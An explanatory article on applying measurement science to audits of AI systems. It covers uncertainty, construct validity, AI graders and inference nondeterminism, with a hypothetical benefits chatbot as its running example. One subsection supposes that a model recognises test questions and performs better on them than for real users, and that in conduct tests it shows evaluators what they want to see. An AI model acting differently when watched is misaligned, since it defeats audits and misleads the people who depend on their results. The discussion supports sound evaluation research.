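# Measurement Science in Routine Audits of AI Systems

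## What measurement science and auditing are

Measurement science, also called metrology, is the study of how to measure and how to state the uncertainty that remains in a result. An audit is a systematic check of a system against stated claims or standards, whose results go to someone who can act on them. Organisations now rely on chatbots, ranking systems and classifiers whose output can vary from one request to the next and can change when a supplier updates the software. Anyone who audits such a system needs measurement science to judge how good the check is, which quite often nobody knows. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the AI centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Steed and Bergman observe that many evaluations of AI systems don't make clear exactly what the evaluators measured, let alone whether the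 measurement was valid.

### The words, on a kitchen scale

Metrologists take their terms from the International Vocabulary of Metrology, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains on behalf of eight international organisations. The third edition (JCGM, 2012) defines metrology as the science of measurement and its application, in any field. A kitchen scale can illustrate the terms used here.

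The measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure. A cook weighing a bowl of flour has to specify whether the measurand includes the bowl, and whether it is the flour straight from the packet or after an hour in a damp kitchen. JCGM gives the example of a steel rod whose length someone wants to know at 20 °C but measures in a room at 23 °C. The rod is longer at 23 °C, so even an accurate ruler gives the wrong length until someone corrects for the temperature. The definition of the measurand therefore has to include the conditions. Some detail always stays unspecified, and a better instrument cannot reduce the uncertainty this leaves, which is called definitional uncertainty.

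Now the cook borrows a reference weight of 500 g and puts it on the scale five times. The scale shows 503, 505, 504, 502 and 506 g. Measurement error is the measured value minus the reference value, so the errors are +3, +5, +4, +2 and +6 g, and they average +4 g. Each reading splits into parts:

reading = reference value + systematic error + random error

506 g = 500 g + 4 g + 2 g

Systematic error is the part of the error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when the cook repeats the weighing. The 4 g is an estimate of it. Metrologists call that estimate bias, a word that means something different to people who study discrimination. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably. Averaging more readings reduces the random error but leaves the 4 g unchanged. Without the reference weight, the cook would see five readings in close agreement and not know that all of them are too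 high.

How closely the readings agree depends on what the cook allows to change between them. Repeatability is agreement between readings taken under the same conditions, with the same cook, scale, procedure and kitchen, over a short time. In this example, it is expressed by the standard deviation of the five readings, 1.58 g. Reproducibility is agreement when other cooks weigh the same thing in other kitchens on other scales. It is normally worse than repeatability because more can go wrong. With an AI system, more things can change between measurements, including the wording of a question and the settings of the software.

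Stability is whether an instrument keeps measuring the same way over time. If the cook puts the same 500 g weight on the scale every Sunday and the reading gradually rises from 504 to 509 g by the summer, the scale has drifted. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the online edition of the vocabulary, lists stability and drift among the properties of measuring devices. In an AI audit, the worry is more often that the system being measured has changed, although the instrument can change as well.

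Uncertainty is the range within which the true value can reasonably be expected to lie. Suppose the cook weighs some flour, reads 304 g, subtracts the known 4 g (assuming the offset is the same at this weight) and gets 300 g. A single reading scatters by 1.58 g. The correction of 4 g is itself an average of only five readings, so it has a scatter of its own, 1.58/√5, or 0.71 g. Independent doubts combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

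u = √(1.58² + 0.71²) ≈ 1.73 g

Metrologists commonly double this figure, which gives 300 g ± 3.5 g, though a careful metrologist would choose a larger multiplier with so few readings. The range covers more than the scatter in the readings, because JCGM also counts doubts about corrections and reference values as part of uncertainty, including those that come from a calibration certificate or from experience rather than from repeated readings.

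Metrologists have been arguing over the formal definition of uncertainty, which is mathematical and describes the dispersion of values. A proposal for the fourth edition would have replaced it with a plainer one that is easier to keep in mind, "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". About 900 people attended a webinar on the proposal in July 2025. Of the 450 or so who gave an opinion, two-thirds were in favour, and half, including some of those in favour, wanted more justification. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the drafters went back to the old wording, and the committee agreed to send the draft out for a six-month vote.

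These concepts can apply to a chatbot's written answers as a group, though on a strict reading they do not apply to a single answer. JCGM's definition of measurement excludes properties without a magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample, and "right" or "wrong" is a property of that sort. But counting does qualify as measurement, and the share of wrong answers among several hundred is a ratio of two counts. That share is therefore a quantity, and someone can ask about its repeatability, error and uncertainty just as they would for flour.

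### A benefits chatbot, its grader and what lies between them

An imaginary government agency pays benefits and runs a chatbot on its website. People describe their circumstances and ask whether they qualify. For example, a single parent who works twenty hours a week asks about help with the rent.

The agency's auditors hold a test panel, a fixed set of 400 such questions that they put to the chatbot again and again. Each question has a reference answer, which the auditors treat as correct and which they worked out from the benefit rules in force on a stated date. A grader, who may be a member of staff or may be another AI model, compares each of the chatbot's answers with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong. Then

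system error rate = number of wrong answers / 400

so a single question moves the result by a quarter of a percentage point.

In an AI audit, "error" can mean a mistake the system makes or a mistake in measuring the system, and confusing the two causes trouble. If a chatbot misinforms one user in five and the auditors report exactly that rate, the system error rate is high but the measurement error is zero. JCGM warns against the same confusion in factories, between production errors and measurement errors.

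In AI audits, people often confuse the chatbot being measured, the instrument that measures it and the serving infrastructure. The instrument consists of the panel, the reference answers and the grader. The serving infrastructure is the servers and software that carry a question to the model and bring the answer back, and it can disturb a measurement as a wobbly table disturbs a kitchen scale. It includes the routing that sends a request to one version of the model or another, limits on length, time-outs, and stored answers that the software reuses to save money.

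Suppose the grader marks the chatbot's answer to the rent question as wrong. The chatbot may have misapplied the rule, the grader may have misread a correct answer because of its unusual wording, or a length limit may have cut off a correct answer before the sentence that mattered. Each of these adds one to the count of wrong answers, but each needs a different repair. For example, retraining staff or rewriting the chatbot's instructions does not change a length limit.

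The auditors can separate some of these causes with fairly little effort if they keep every raw answer. Grading the stored answers again holds the chatbot and the infrastructure fixed, so any change in the result comes from the grader. Sending the questions again is less informative, because the new answers depend on both the chatbot and the infrastructure, and both may have changed. To tell those two apart, the auditors need records of which version of the chatbot answered, when it answered, and whether the whole text arrived. The agency may not have those records, since many agencies would rent the model from a company.

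AI graders need extra scrutiny. In *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook last updated in June 2026, Truong and Koyejo point out that an AI model acting as a judge can have a position bias, a preference that depends on where an answer appears in the list being compared. Such a judge may give the same verdict every time, so its results look reliable and a reliability analysis does not expose the bias, as with the 4 g error on the kitchen scale.

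The boundary between the chatbot and the infrastructure is partly a matter of choice. The agency's software probably adds hidden instructions and extracts from the rules to every question. A claimant would call all of that the chatbot, while an engineer at the model's supplier would count only the model. Either boundary can work, as long as the auditors write it down before testing and don't change it afterwards.

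### What makes a check an audit

*Auditing AI*, a short book (MIT Press, 2026), defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system. The Marquand House Collective, whose eleven members include computer scientists, lawyers and policy specialists, wrote the book. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) quotes this definition and adds that an audit produces information, which somebody else has to understand and use before anyone is held to account.

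An early case shows both halves. American Airlines built a reservation system called SABRE, which travel agents used to book seats on many airlines. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from the search results, and they compiled data on the pattern. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview with Danaé Metaxa, co-author of a book on auditing AI, reports that the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it termed "display bias". The airline's president did not dispute the finding. HASTAC's *Auditing AI*, a review of Metaxa's book, quotes his testimony that preferential display was the reason for creating the system. The rivals' data established what the system did, but a regulator still had to decide that this was unacceptable.

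Diakopoulos sorts audits by who does them, what they check, how and when. The agency's own audit unit audits the benefits chatbot. If the team that built the chatbot ran the 400 questions itself, Diakopoulos would rather call the exercise an "evaluation" or "assurance" than an audit, because the auditor's independence matters so much.

The "what" is a claim or a standard, such as a statement on the agency's website that the chatbot's answers follow the current rules. Auditors also have to choose a scope: the AI model alone, the application that people use, or the way the organisation governs it. The agency's panel tests the application, so it would not reveal whether anyone at the agency reads the complaints. Diakopoulos notes that some effects of AI on society are not suited to audits, such as those that become visible only over a long time.

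The agency's auditors compare a system's inputs with its outputs, which is among the most common methods and does not require looking inside the system. Other auditors read source code, collect data donated by real users, set up fake accounts, or interview the people involved. An audit can take place before or after a system goes into use. Audits of a system already in use can happen once in response to an incident, at regular intervals, which makes them routine, or continuously.

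An audit is different from a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. The agency can learn little from a model's benchmark rank about whether its own chatbot gives claimants the right answer under the agency's rules. Keller and colleagues complain that people read broad abilities into benchmark scores, for example by treating accuracy on a set of mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning". This is a question of construct validity, which means whether a test measures the concept its result is said to describe.

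A one-off test could use the same 400 questions. The agency runs them before launch and files the score. This may be good work, but the score describes the chatbot as it was that week, and the test is not an audit if nobody compares the score with a stated claim or passes it to someone with the power to act.

Monitoring continuously tracks a system in use, including how many people ask questions, how often the chatbot declines to answer, and how many people complain. Because live questions arrive without reference answers, monitoring can quickly show that something has changed, but seldom whether the answers were right. An audit can be continuous too, so the difference is small, but a continuous audit still checks the system against a standard, and someone is waiting for the result.

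A company under financial audit has to hand over its books, but AI audits typically happen from the outside, without the company's consent or cooperation, as Metaxa says in the interview. They have as much in common with the studies that social scientists began in the 1960s to find out whether employers and lenders obeyed the new civil rights laws. Metaxa defines an AI audit as working without direct access to the system's internals. Diakopoulos uses the term more broadly, to include internal auditors and those who can inspect the model itself. The broader sense is more useful for routine audits, because organisations will carry out many of them on systems they run or rent.

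Metaxa's group did an audit similar to the benefits example. The researchers built a set of reference answers on abortion law across the US states, asked chatbots including ChatGPT and Claude many questions that real people might ask, and scored thousands of responses. Accuracy averaged around 78%, but was as high as 99% in Vermont and as low as 44% in North Dakota. The chatbots tended to do worse where the law was more restrictive. The group also estimated that over 1.3 million people could be getting wrong information at any given time, though this is not a count of people who were actually misled. The accuracy figures are firmer, and they show that the average may be a poor guide to how accurate the answers are for a particular person's state.

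### Who is bringing the two fields together

NIST has long experience of measurement in general, and its AI centre has tried to list what is missing for measuring AI. The list that Keller and colleagues published has three headings: whether a measurement is valid, how to interpret results and claims, and how to measure systems in real use. The questions under these headings are practical. How sensitive is a result to the wording of the prompt? When should an AI model act as grader, and how can evaluators check it? How should evaluators identify and communicate the sources of uncertainty? What details must a report contain? The post offers no methods for answering these open questions.

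The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and published the list under that name. It is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The later documents NIST lists for the centre include one arguing that evaluators should state explicitly which statistical model they use to analyse their results, and another on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release.

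In Britain the work has gone to the national metrology institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which also works on data quality and traceability. NPL announced a Centre for AI Measurement in January 2026. The official contract notice, Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), lists its value as £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026. In *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for the opening on 10 November, NPL promises methods for defining what is being measured and quantifying uncertainty, and support for companies that develop ways of testing AI.

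The centre was still choosing which problems to work on first that autumn, and its call for evidence ran until 9 October. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explained that a test score alone is of limited use to a buyer, who also needs to know the test conditions, the uncertainty in the result and how far the result applies to the buyer's own setting.

In their Stanford textbook, by contrast, Truong and Koyejo treat evaluation as inference, in which one estimates a hidden property, such as an ability, from observed answers. Much of their mathematics comes from educational and psychological testing, which measures people by their answers to questions. That makes it a natural fit for chatbots, perhaps more so than methods for measuring physical objects such as steel rods.

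It also means that the two traditions use different words. Truong and Koyejo define reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the systems under test. The metrologists' vocabulary has no entry for reliability, and an engineer may well take it to mean that a machine seldom breaks down. The committee's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025, and JCGM records that one of the needs it identified was a terminology that both communities recognise.

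## Deciding what is being measured

The benefits agency promises on its website that its chatbot is accurate. The auditors can count how many of the 400 panel questions it gets wrong, but someone first has to decide that this count is what "accurate" means. If that decision is bad, careful testing won't fix it.

### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have dealt with this problem for decades, because they study things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this approach to computing. They call the unobservable concept a construct, and the statistical link between it and something observable a measurement model. A second model describes the errors in observation. As with the kitchen scale, errors in measuring a person's height have a systematic part, which can differ between groups.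 On dating websites, for example, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by a larger amount.

Socioeconomic status is harder to measure. The simplest method uses income as a stand-in, which assumes that status equals income and that recorded income equals actual income. The first assumption fails for an artist with a fortune and no salary. The second failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, in a case that Jacobs and Wallach take from Human Rights Watch. The software added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could have both payments counted in the same window. The software then calculated a monthly wage of £2,000 instead of £1,000, and the claimant lost benefits.

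Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt this approach to chatbots and other generative AI. They separate the broad concept, with its competing meanings, from an explicit definition, and the definition from the instrument and the measurements it produces. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluators first choose the groups, list linguistic patterns such as comparing people to animals, and decide to add up the occurrences. They then recruit annotators and write instructions. Wallach and colleagues criticise AI researchers for often skipping the definition. For example, two popular benchmarks for stereotyping left crowdworkers to decide whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

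For an auditor, this comes down to four steps: state the concept, define it, choose an observable stand-in and fix the conditions. The benefits chatbot might get these entries:

| Concept | Definition | Observable stand-in | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Answers agree with the benefit rules | Share of panel answers that match the reference answers | Rules in force on a stated date, one version of the chatbot |
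| Fair | People with irregular pay get correct answers as often as people with a monthly salary | Difference between the error rates for the two groups | Questions identical except for the pay pattern |
| Safe | The chatbot does not advise entitled people to give up a claim | Number of such answers on the panel | Panel includes confused and incomplete questions |

Every entry can be disputed, but the disputes are of different kinds. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), which is about AI as a research instrument, uses "observational validity" for whether a procedure applies a definition faithfully, and reserves "construct validity" for whether the definition serves the wider question. If the grader misreads the benefit rules, the problem is observational validity, and the agency can train the grader. Better grading will not help if claimants say that the answers are correct but incomprehensible,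 because they are objecting to the definition of "accurate".

### Three measurands for one chatbot

The agency might want to know the share of panel questions the chatbot answers correctly, the share of real users it gives correct information, or the share of users who then receive what they are owed. These are three measurands, and their values can differ greatly.

Suppose 320 of the panel questions describe people with steady pay and 80 describe people with irregular pay. The chatbot gets 304 of the first group right (95%) and 56 of the second (70%). That makes 360 out of 400, or 90%. But people with irregular pay have more reason to ask, and suppose they are half of the real users. Then the expected share of correct answers is

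0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

Even this is optimistic, because real users leave out facts that the panel questions include, call benefits by the wrong name, and stop reading before the important sentence.

For the third measurand, consider only users who are entitled to money, and assume that the chatbot tells 82.5% of them the right thing. If two-thirds of those people apply and the agency pays nine in ten applicants correctly, then

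0.825 × 2/3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.495

so about half receive what they are owed, assuming that nobody gets there by another route. Making every answer correct would raise this only to 60%. Getting everyone who hears the right answer to apply would raise it to 74%. If the payment software had the Universal Credit fault, the third figure would fall while the panel score stayed at 90%.

The panel score is also by far the easiest to get. To measure what real users learn, the auditors need a sample of real conversations and a caseworker to establish each person's circumstances. To measure what users receive, they have to link conversations to payment records months later, which also raises privacy questions. Many organisations can't do even the first of these themselves. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) points out that organisations without their own evaluation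 staff have to use ready-made tests, which are rarely designed for the questions those organisations care about most.

A reasonable compromise is to run the panel every month and occasionally do the expensive study to find out whether the panel score predicts anything about payments. Jacobs and Wallach would call this a check of predictive validity. Until someone has done this check, a report on the panel should not mention payments.

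### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing well

The best-known case of a badly chosen measurand comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and extra attention from nurses, and they use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used example, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software automatically put patients forward for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile.

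The concept was the need for care, and the stand-in was the next year's medical costs. This choice was reasonable because sick people cost more to treat, insurers already hold the data, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who compared predictions with costs would have found very little wrong.

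Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with illness instead. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but the costs it predicted already reflected the unequal spending.

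To see how much this mattered, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe this as what a closer measure of need would have achieved. That overstates what any real algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which an algorithm would have to predict.

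The researchers also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the prediction target. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with total cost as the target, 21.0% with avoidable cost, and 26.7% with active chronic conditions, nearly double the share with total cost. The group chosen by predicted chronic conditions accounted for less of the total cost than the group chosen by predicted cost (12.1% compared with 16.5%), but for more of the active chronic conditions (14.8% compared with 10.5%), which is closer to what the programme was for.

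Doctors had a say in who enrolled but did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that followed the scores without regard to race.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Using a new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process.

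### Steady numbers that miss the concept

Repeatability does not prevent this kind of mistake. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) examined 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation, each from an organisation or person who had also answered survey questions on the same subjects. An AI model scored each submission five times, from 0 to 5, for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explaining AI decisions. The five runs agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients above 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement. But the scores correlated only weakly with the survey answers, at 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explanations.

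This doesn't prove that the AI scores were wrong. The model was asked whether a text talks about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. The researchers used only one model, and they don't treat the survey as the truth either. Compared with other respondents, business associations sounded much more worried in their public submissions than in their survey answers, so the texts may partly reflect what organisations want a regulator to hear. But checking only the agreement between runs would not have revealed any of this.

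Social scientists have checks that can expose such a gap. Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity, including whether results look plausible, whether the stand-in covers the whole concept, and what happens when people act on the numbers. Two of the seven are fairly easy to compute. A measure should agree with other good measures of the same concept (convergent validity) and should not track different concepts too closely (discriminant validity). The AI's rights score failed on both, because it correlated only 0.18 with the survey question on rights and almost as much, 0.16, with the one on explanations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should move together and should correlate less with scores on unrelated benchmarks.

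Agreement between measures can mislead when the measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of tools that predict reoffending. Two such tools may agree because both count arrests as crimes, which misses crimes that led to no arrest and includes false arrests. Two panels that the same staff wrote from the same guidebook could also agree because of a shared flaw.

The problem gets worse when a test has several stages. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, looks at tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, often in conversation with a simulated user. In one set of experiments that Caban cites, agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI model played the user. Graders can agree completely about such conversations, but then they agree about a distorted input. In another study, agents that did nothing at all passed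 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. Caban proposes multiplying the losses. If the tasks keep 70% of the valid signal, the simulated users 80% and the graders 75%, then

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

Caban rightly calls the model a heuristic, since nobody knows how to measure "70% of the valid signal" and the multiplication assumes that the stages fail independently. The model is still useful as a reminder that a good grader cannot make up for a bad task.

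One practical response is to withhold a score until the instrument has passed more than a repeatability check. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (Kong and Cao, 2026) takes this approach in an audit of repeated elements on websites. The AI model has to rank pages correctly when the researchers deliberately add repetition, point to elements that are really on the page, and not give the same answer to nearly everything. Two small models produced recurring outputs but failed other checks, and one of them mostly echoed its input. The audit withheld both models' scores and kept their raw answers for inspection.

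Auditors who borrow a published benchmark can't assume that its makers settled what it measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) had any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are rough, because agreement on the papers that two experts reviewed was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect).

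Bean and colleagues also show that a borrowed test can have hidden conditions. A mathematics exam written for students without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score on it would not predict how a model performs with larger ones.

### When the model recognises the test

Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them. If a model behaves differently as a result, the measurand changes from "what the system does" to "what the system does when it recognises a test".

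Suppose the model behind the benefits chatbot recognises three-quarters of the panel questions as a test, perhaps because they are tidier than anything a real claimant writes. It gets 95% of those right and 75% of the others. The panel score is

0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 75% = 90%

while real users, whose questions don't look like a test, get correct answers 75% of the time. The auditors could repeat the panel every week and get 90% every week.

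A gap this large seems unlikely for benefit questions, since a model has little reason to hold back a correct answer. The concern is more serious for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent takes unauthorised actions, because a model may have learned what evaluators want to see. A clean result before release then describes how the model behaves under test conditions, and evaluators need separate evidence to extend it to ordinary use. A bad result is also harder to interpret, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may do things it would not otherwise do.

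Auditors can make the model less likely to recognise panel questions by writing them in the style of real conversations and mixing them into live traffic. They can also ask the same question in a tidy and an untidy form and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the form matters, though the cause may be the untidiness itself rather than the model recognising the tidy version. If the answers don't differ, that is mildly reassuring, but the model may have recognised both versions.

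There is no settled method yet. Keller and colleagues list as an open question how well tests before deployment predict a system's functioning, risks and impacts afterwards. They also ask when measurements that use a model's reasoning or internal activity can be more reliable than those based on its outputs alone. More reliable measurements would be especially useful here.

### Effects that an audit may not reach

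Some critics would say that all of this misses the most important effects, because no audit can measure what a system does to society. This objection has some merit. Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI is harder to measure than length because the attributes are poorly defined, the systems change, the evidence is indirect, and behaviour depends on context. Social effects are hard to measure for all of these reasons. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants helped to shape, describes assessing societal impacts as one of the most central goals of risk assessment and as very challenging.

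Parts of "society" can be defined narrowly enough to measure, even though the usual reply is that the whole concept is too big. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, turns the worry that teachers rely too much on AI into something a researcher can observe, namely how often a teacher checks AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes. It also recommends recruiting people who don't use AI, because the technology can affect them too. The benefits agency could do something similar by introducing the chatbot in a randomly chosen half of its districts and comparing how much people entitled to benefits receive in each half, whether or not they used the chatbot.

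Even a randomised trial needs a well-chosen outcome. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that cover only the part of a task that AI makes easier. The number of completed application forms would be one such outcome, since a chatbot may produce more forms without getting anyone more money.

This answers the objection for effects that reach identifiable people within a year or so, but it doesn't help much with slow, diffuse ones. If advice charities close over a decade because people ask chatbots instead, no trial of ordinary length will detect this, and by then there may be no district without a chatbot to compare with. Historians and social researchers are better placed than auditors to study such effects, and auditors should say plainly in their reports that they did not look for them.

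### Who chooses the measurand

The other objection is political. Whoever chooses the measurand decides what counts as success, and the people a system affects seldom take part in that choice. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who measures employee quality by past salary. This measure turns existing gender and racial pay gaps into differences in "quality".

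Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that audits can make this worse. An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, turns it into a technical target, passes a compliance check, and presents the result to the public with the authority of an audit. They call this "bias laundering", and it doesn't require bad faith. Their remedy is a "power test" with four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. They want affected communities to have a say in a system's objectives before deployment, and they note that the EU's AI Act only encourages such participation "where appropriate".

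The benefits agency example supports their argument. The agency saves money whenever an entitled person fails to claim, so it has a reason to prefer the panel score to the share of people who receive what they are owed. The auditors may never notice that someone chose the panel score, because the panel was already in place when they arrived.

Wallach and colleagues argue that people without technical training can challenge a definition if it is a separate document in ordinary language. In their example, people with disabilities might point out that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational", which an engineer could easily miss. Jacobs and Wallach think many disputes about fairness that look mathematical are really about values and should be argued as such. But making a definition public doesn't give anyone the power to change it, and Wallach and colleagues acknowledge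 that better measurements will not inevitably improve how organisations build or use AI.

The power test has its own weakness, which is that most of its questions are answered in words, and two honest auditors could disagree about who "controls" a rented model. The test is more a form of disclosure than a measurement. It cannot replace error rates, and Ragnedda and Ruiu don't intend it to. They propose adding it to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews.

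The political objection is a reason to argue about the measurand rather than to give up on measuring. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the hospital algorithm by measuring something its makers had not chosen to measure. They could do so because they had both the risk scores and the health records, a level of access most outsiders never get. For the benefits chatbot, the auditors could name whoever approved the definition of "accurate", list the rejected alternatives, and let claimants' organisations propose their own measurand. If the agency then refuses to release the payment records needed to measure it, the auditors can report the refusal.

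## Repeatability: the same request asked again

Suppose the benefits agency has settled what its panel measures, and the auditors send the 400 questions to the chatbot twice in one afternoon, using the same version, settings and wording. Some answers still differ, and a few switch from right to wrong. The auditors need to know why this happens and how much of it to expect before they can interpret a change in the score.

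### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every token that could come next, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how the software does this. At temperature 1, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so if "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, about two answers in five will begin with "no". This variation is deliberate, but anyone who wants to repeat a draw exactly can fix the seed, the number that determines the random draws, if the software allows it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a feature in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

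At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, but identical requests often still get different answers because of rounding. A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and because computers store a limited number of digits, the order of the additions can change the result. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

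The order of these additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributes the varying answers of nearly all model servers to changes in load, and therefore in batch size. The company argued that a common earlier explanation, that the parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a computation can give the same result every time for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request is in. A claimant's answer could therefore depend on how many other people are using the same supplier's servers at that moment.

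The rounding differences are tiny, so they change a word only when two tokens nearly tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model through 32,640 steps, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top-scoring token changed in 62 steps (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores were closest. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so the batch was responsible. A rate of 0.19% sounds negligible, but an answer has many steps, and one changed word can send everything after it in another direction. If the steps were independent, an answer of 300 tokens would contain at least one change with a probability of

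1 − 0.9981³⁰⁰ ≈ 43%

Auditors can miss the problem if they test under convenient conditions. For one model and chip, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 8 or 16 shifted the scores in more than half the steps when the texts were 384 tokens long, but in none when they were 512 tokens. A repeatability test should therefore use questions as long as the real ones and run when the server is busy.

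Most of this variation doesn't show up in averages. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three levels of load. With one model, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With the other, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Yet accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for one model and between 94.6% and 94.9% for the other.

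### Adding in the same order, and what it costs

Engineers can keep other users' requests from affecting an output by making the software add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. This is called batch-invariant computation. In a test by LMSYS, one prompt produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials in SGLang's ordinary mode and only one in its batch-invariant mode.

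Batch-invariant software is slower because it can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. LMSYS reports a slowdown of 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version and 34.35% on average for its own. On larger models spread over four chips, Xin and colleagues found that the batch-invariant modes of SGLang and of vLLM, a similar program, took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the ordinary modes. Newer methods cause much less slowdown. The one Xin and colleagues propose keeps the fast routines but fixes in advance which of them the software uses, and it takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch, with an overhead of between 5.4% and 6.9%.

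Suppliers have had little reason to offer repeatable answers to everybody. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling eleven requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the server's output fell by 56%. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta. An agency that rents its model can't switch the feature on, because only the server's operator can.

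### A study that never got past its own instrument

Small changes in wording between replies may be harmless in a chatbot, but when the model is the grader, they are noise in the measuring instrument. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) set out to test whether a rented AI model can predict from a partly written solution whether the final answer will be right. They preregistered the work, fixing their methods and pass marks before collecting the data, and required the model to qualify as a measuring instrument first. It failed in two separate campaigns, so they never tested their original question. The campaigns took 52,988 request attempts, but the two verdicts rest on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

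In one campaign, the model judged four worked solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. It saw part of a solution and gave the probability that the final answer was correct. The researchers repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session and checked whether the model ranked the four solutions in the same order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.400, below the minimum of 0.90 they had set beforehand.

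In the other campaign, the model ranked ten solutions at once. At least 24 hours later, the researchers resent 100 of these requests, identical to the last byte. The model returned the same ranking in 78 cases, short of the 99% needed to pass.

Nothing in the technical records indicated a problem. Every request in these two tests got a reply in the right format, and the supplier reported the same model name throughout, so an engineer checking the logs would have passed both runs.

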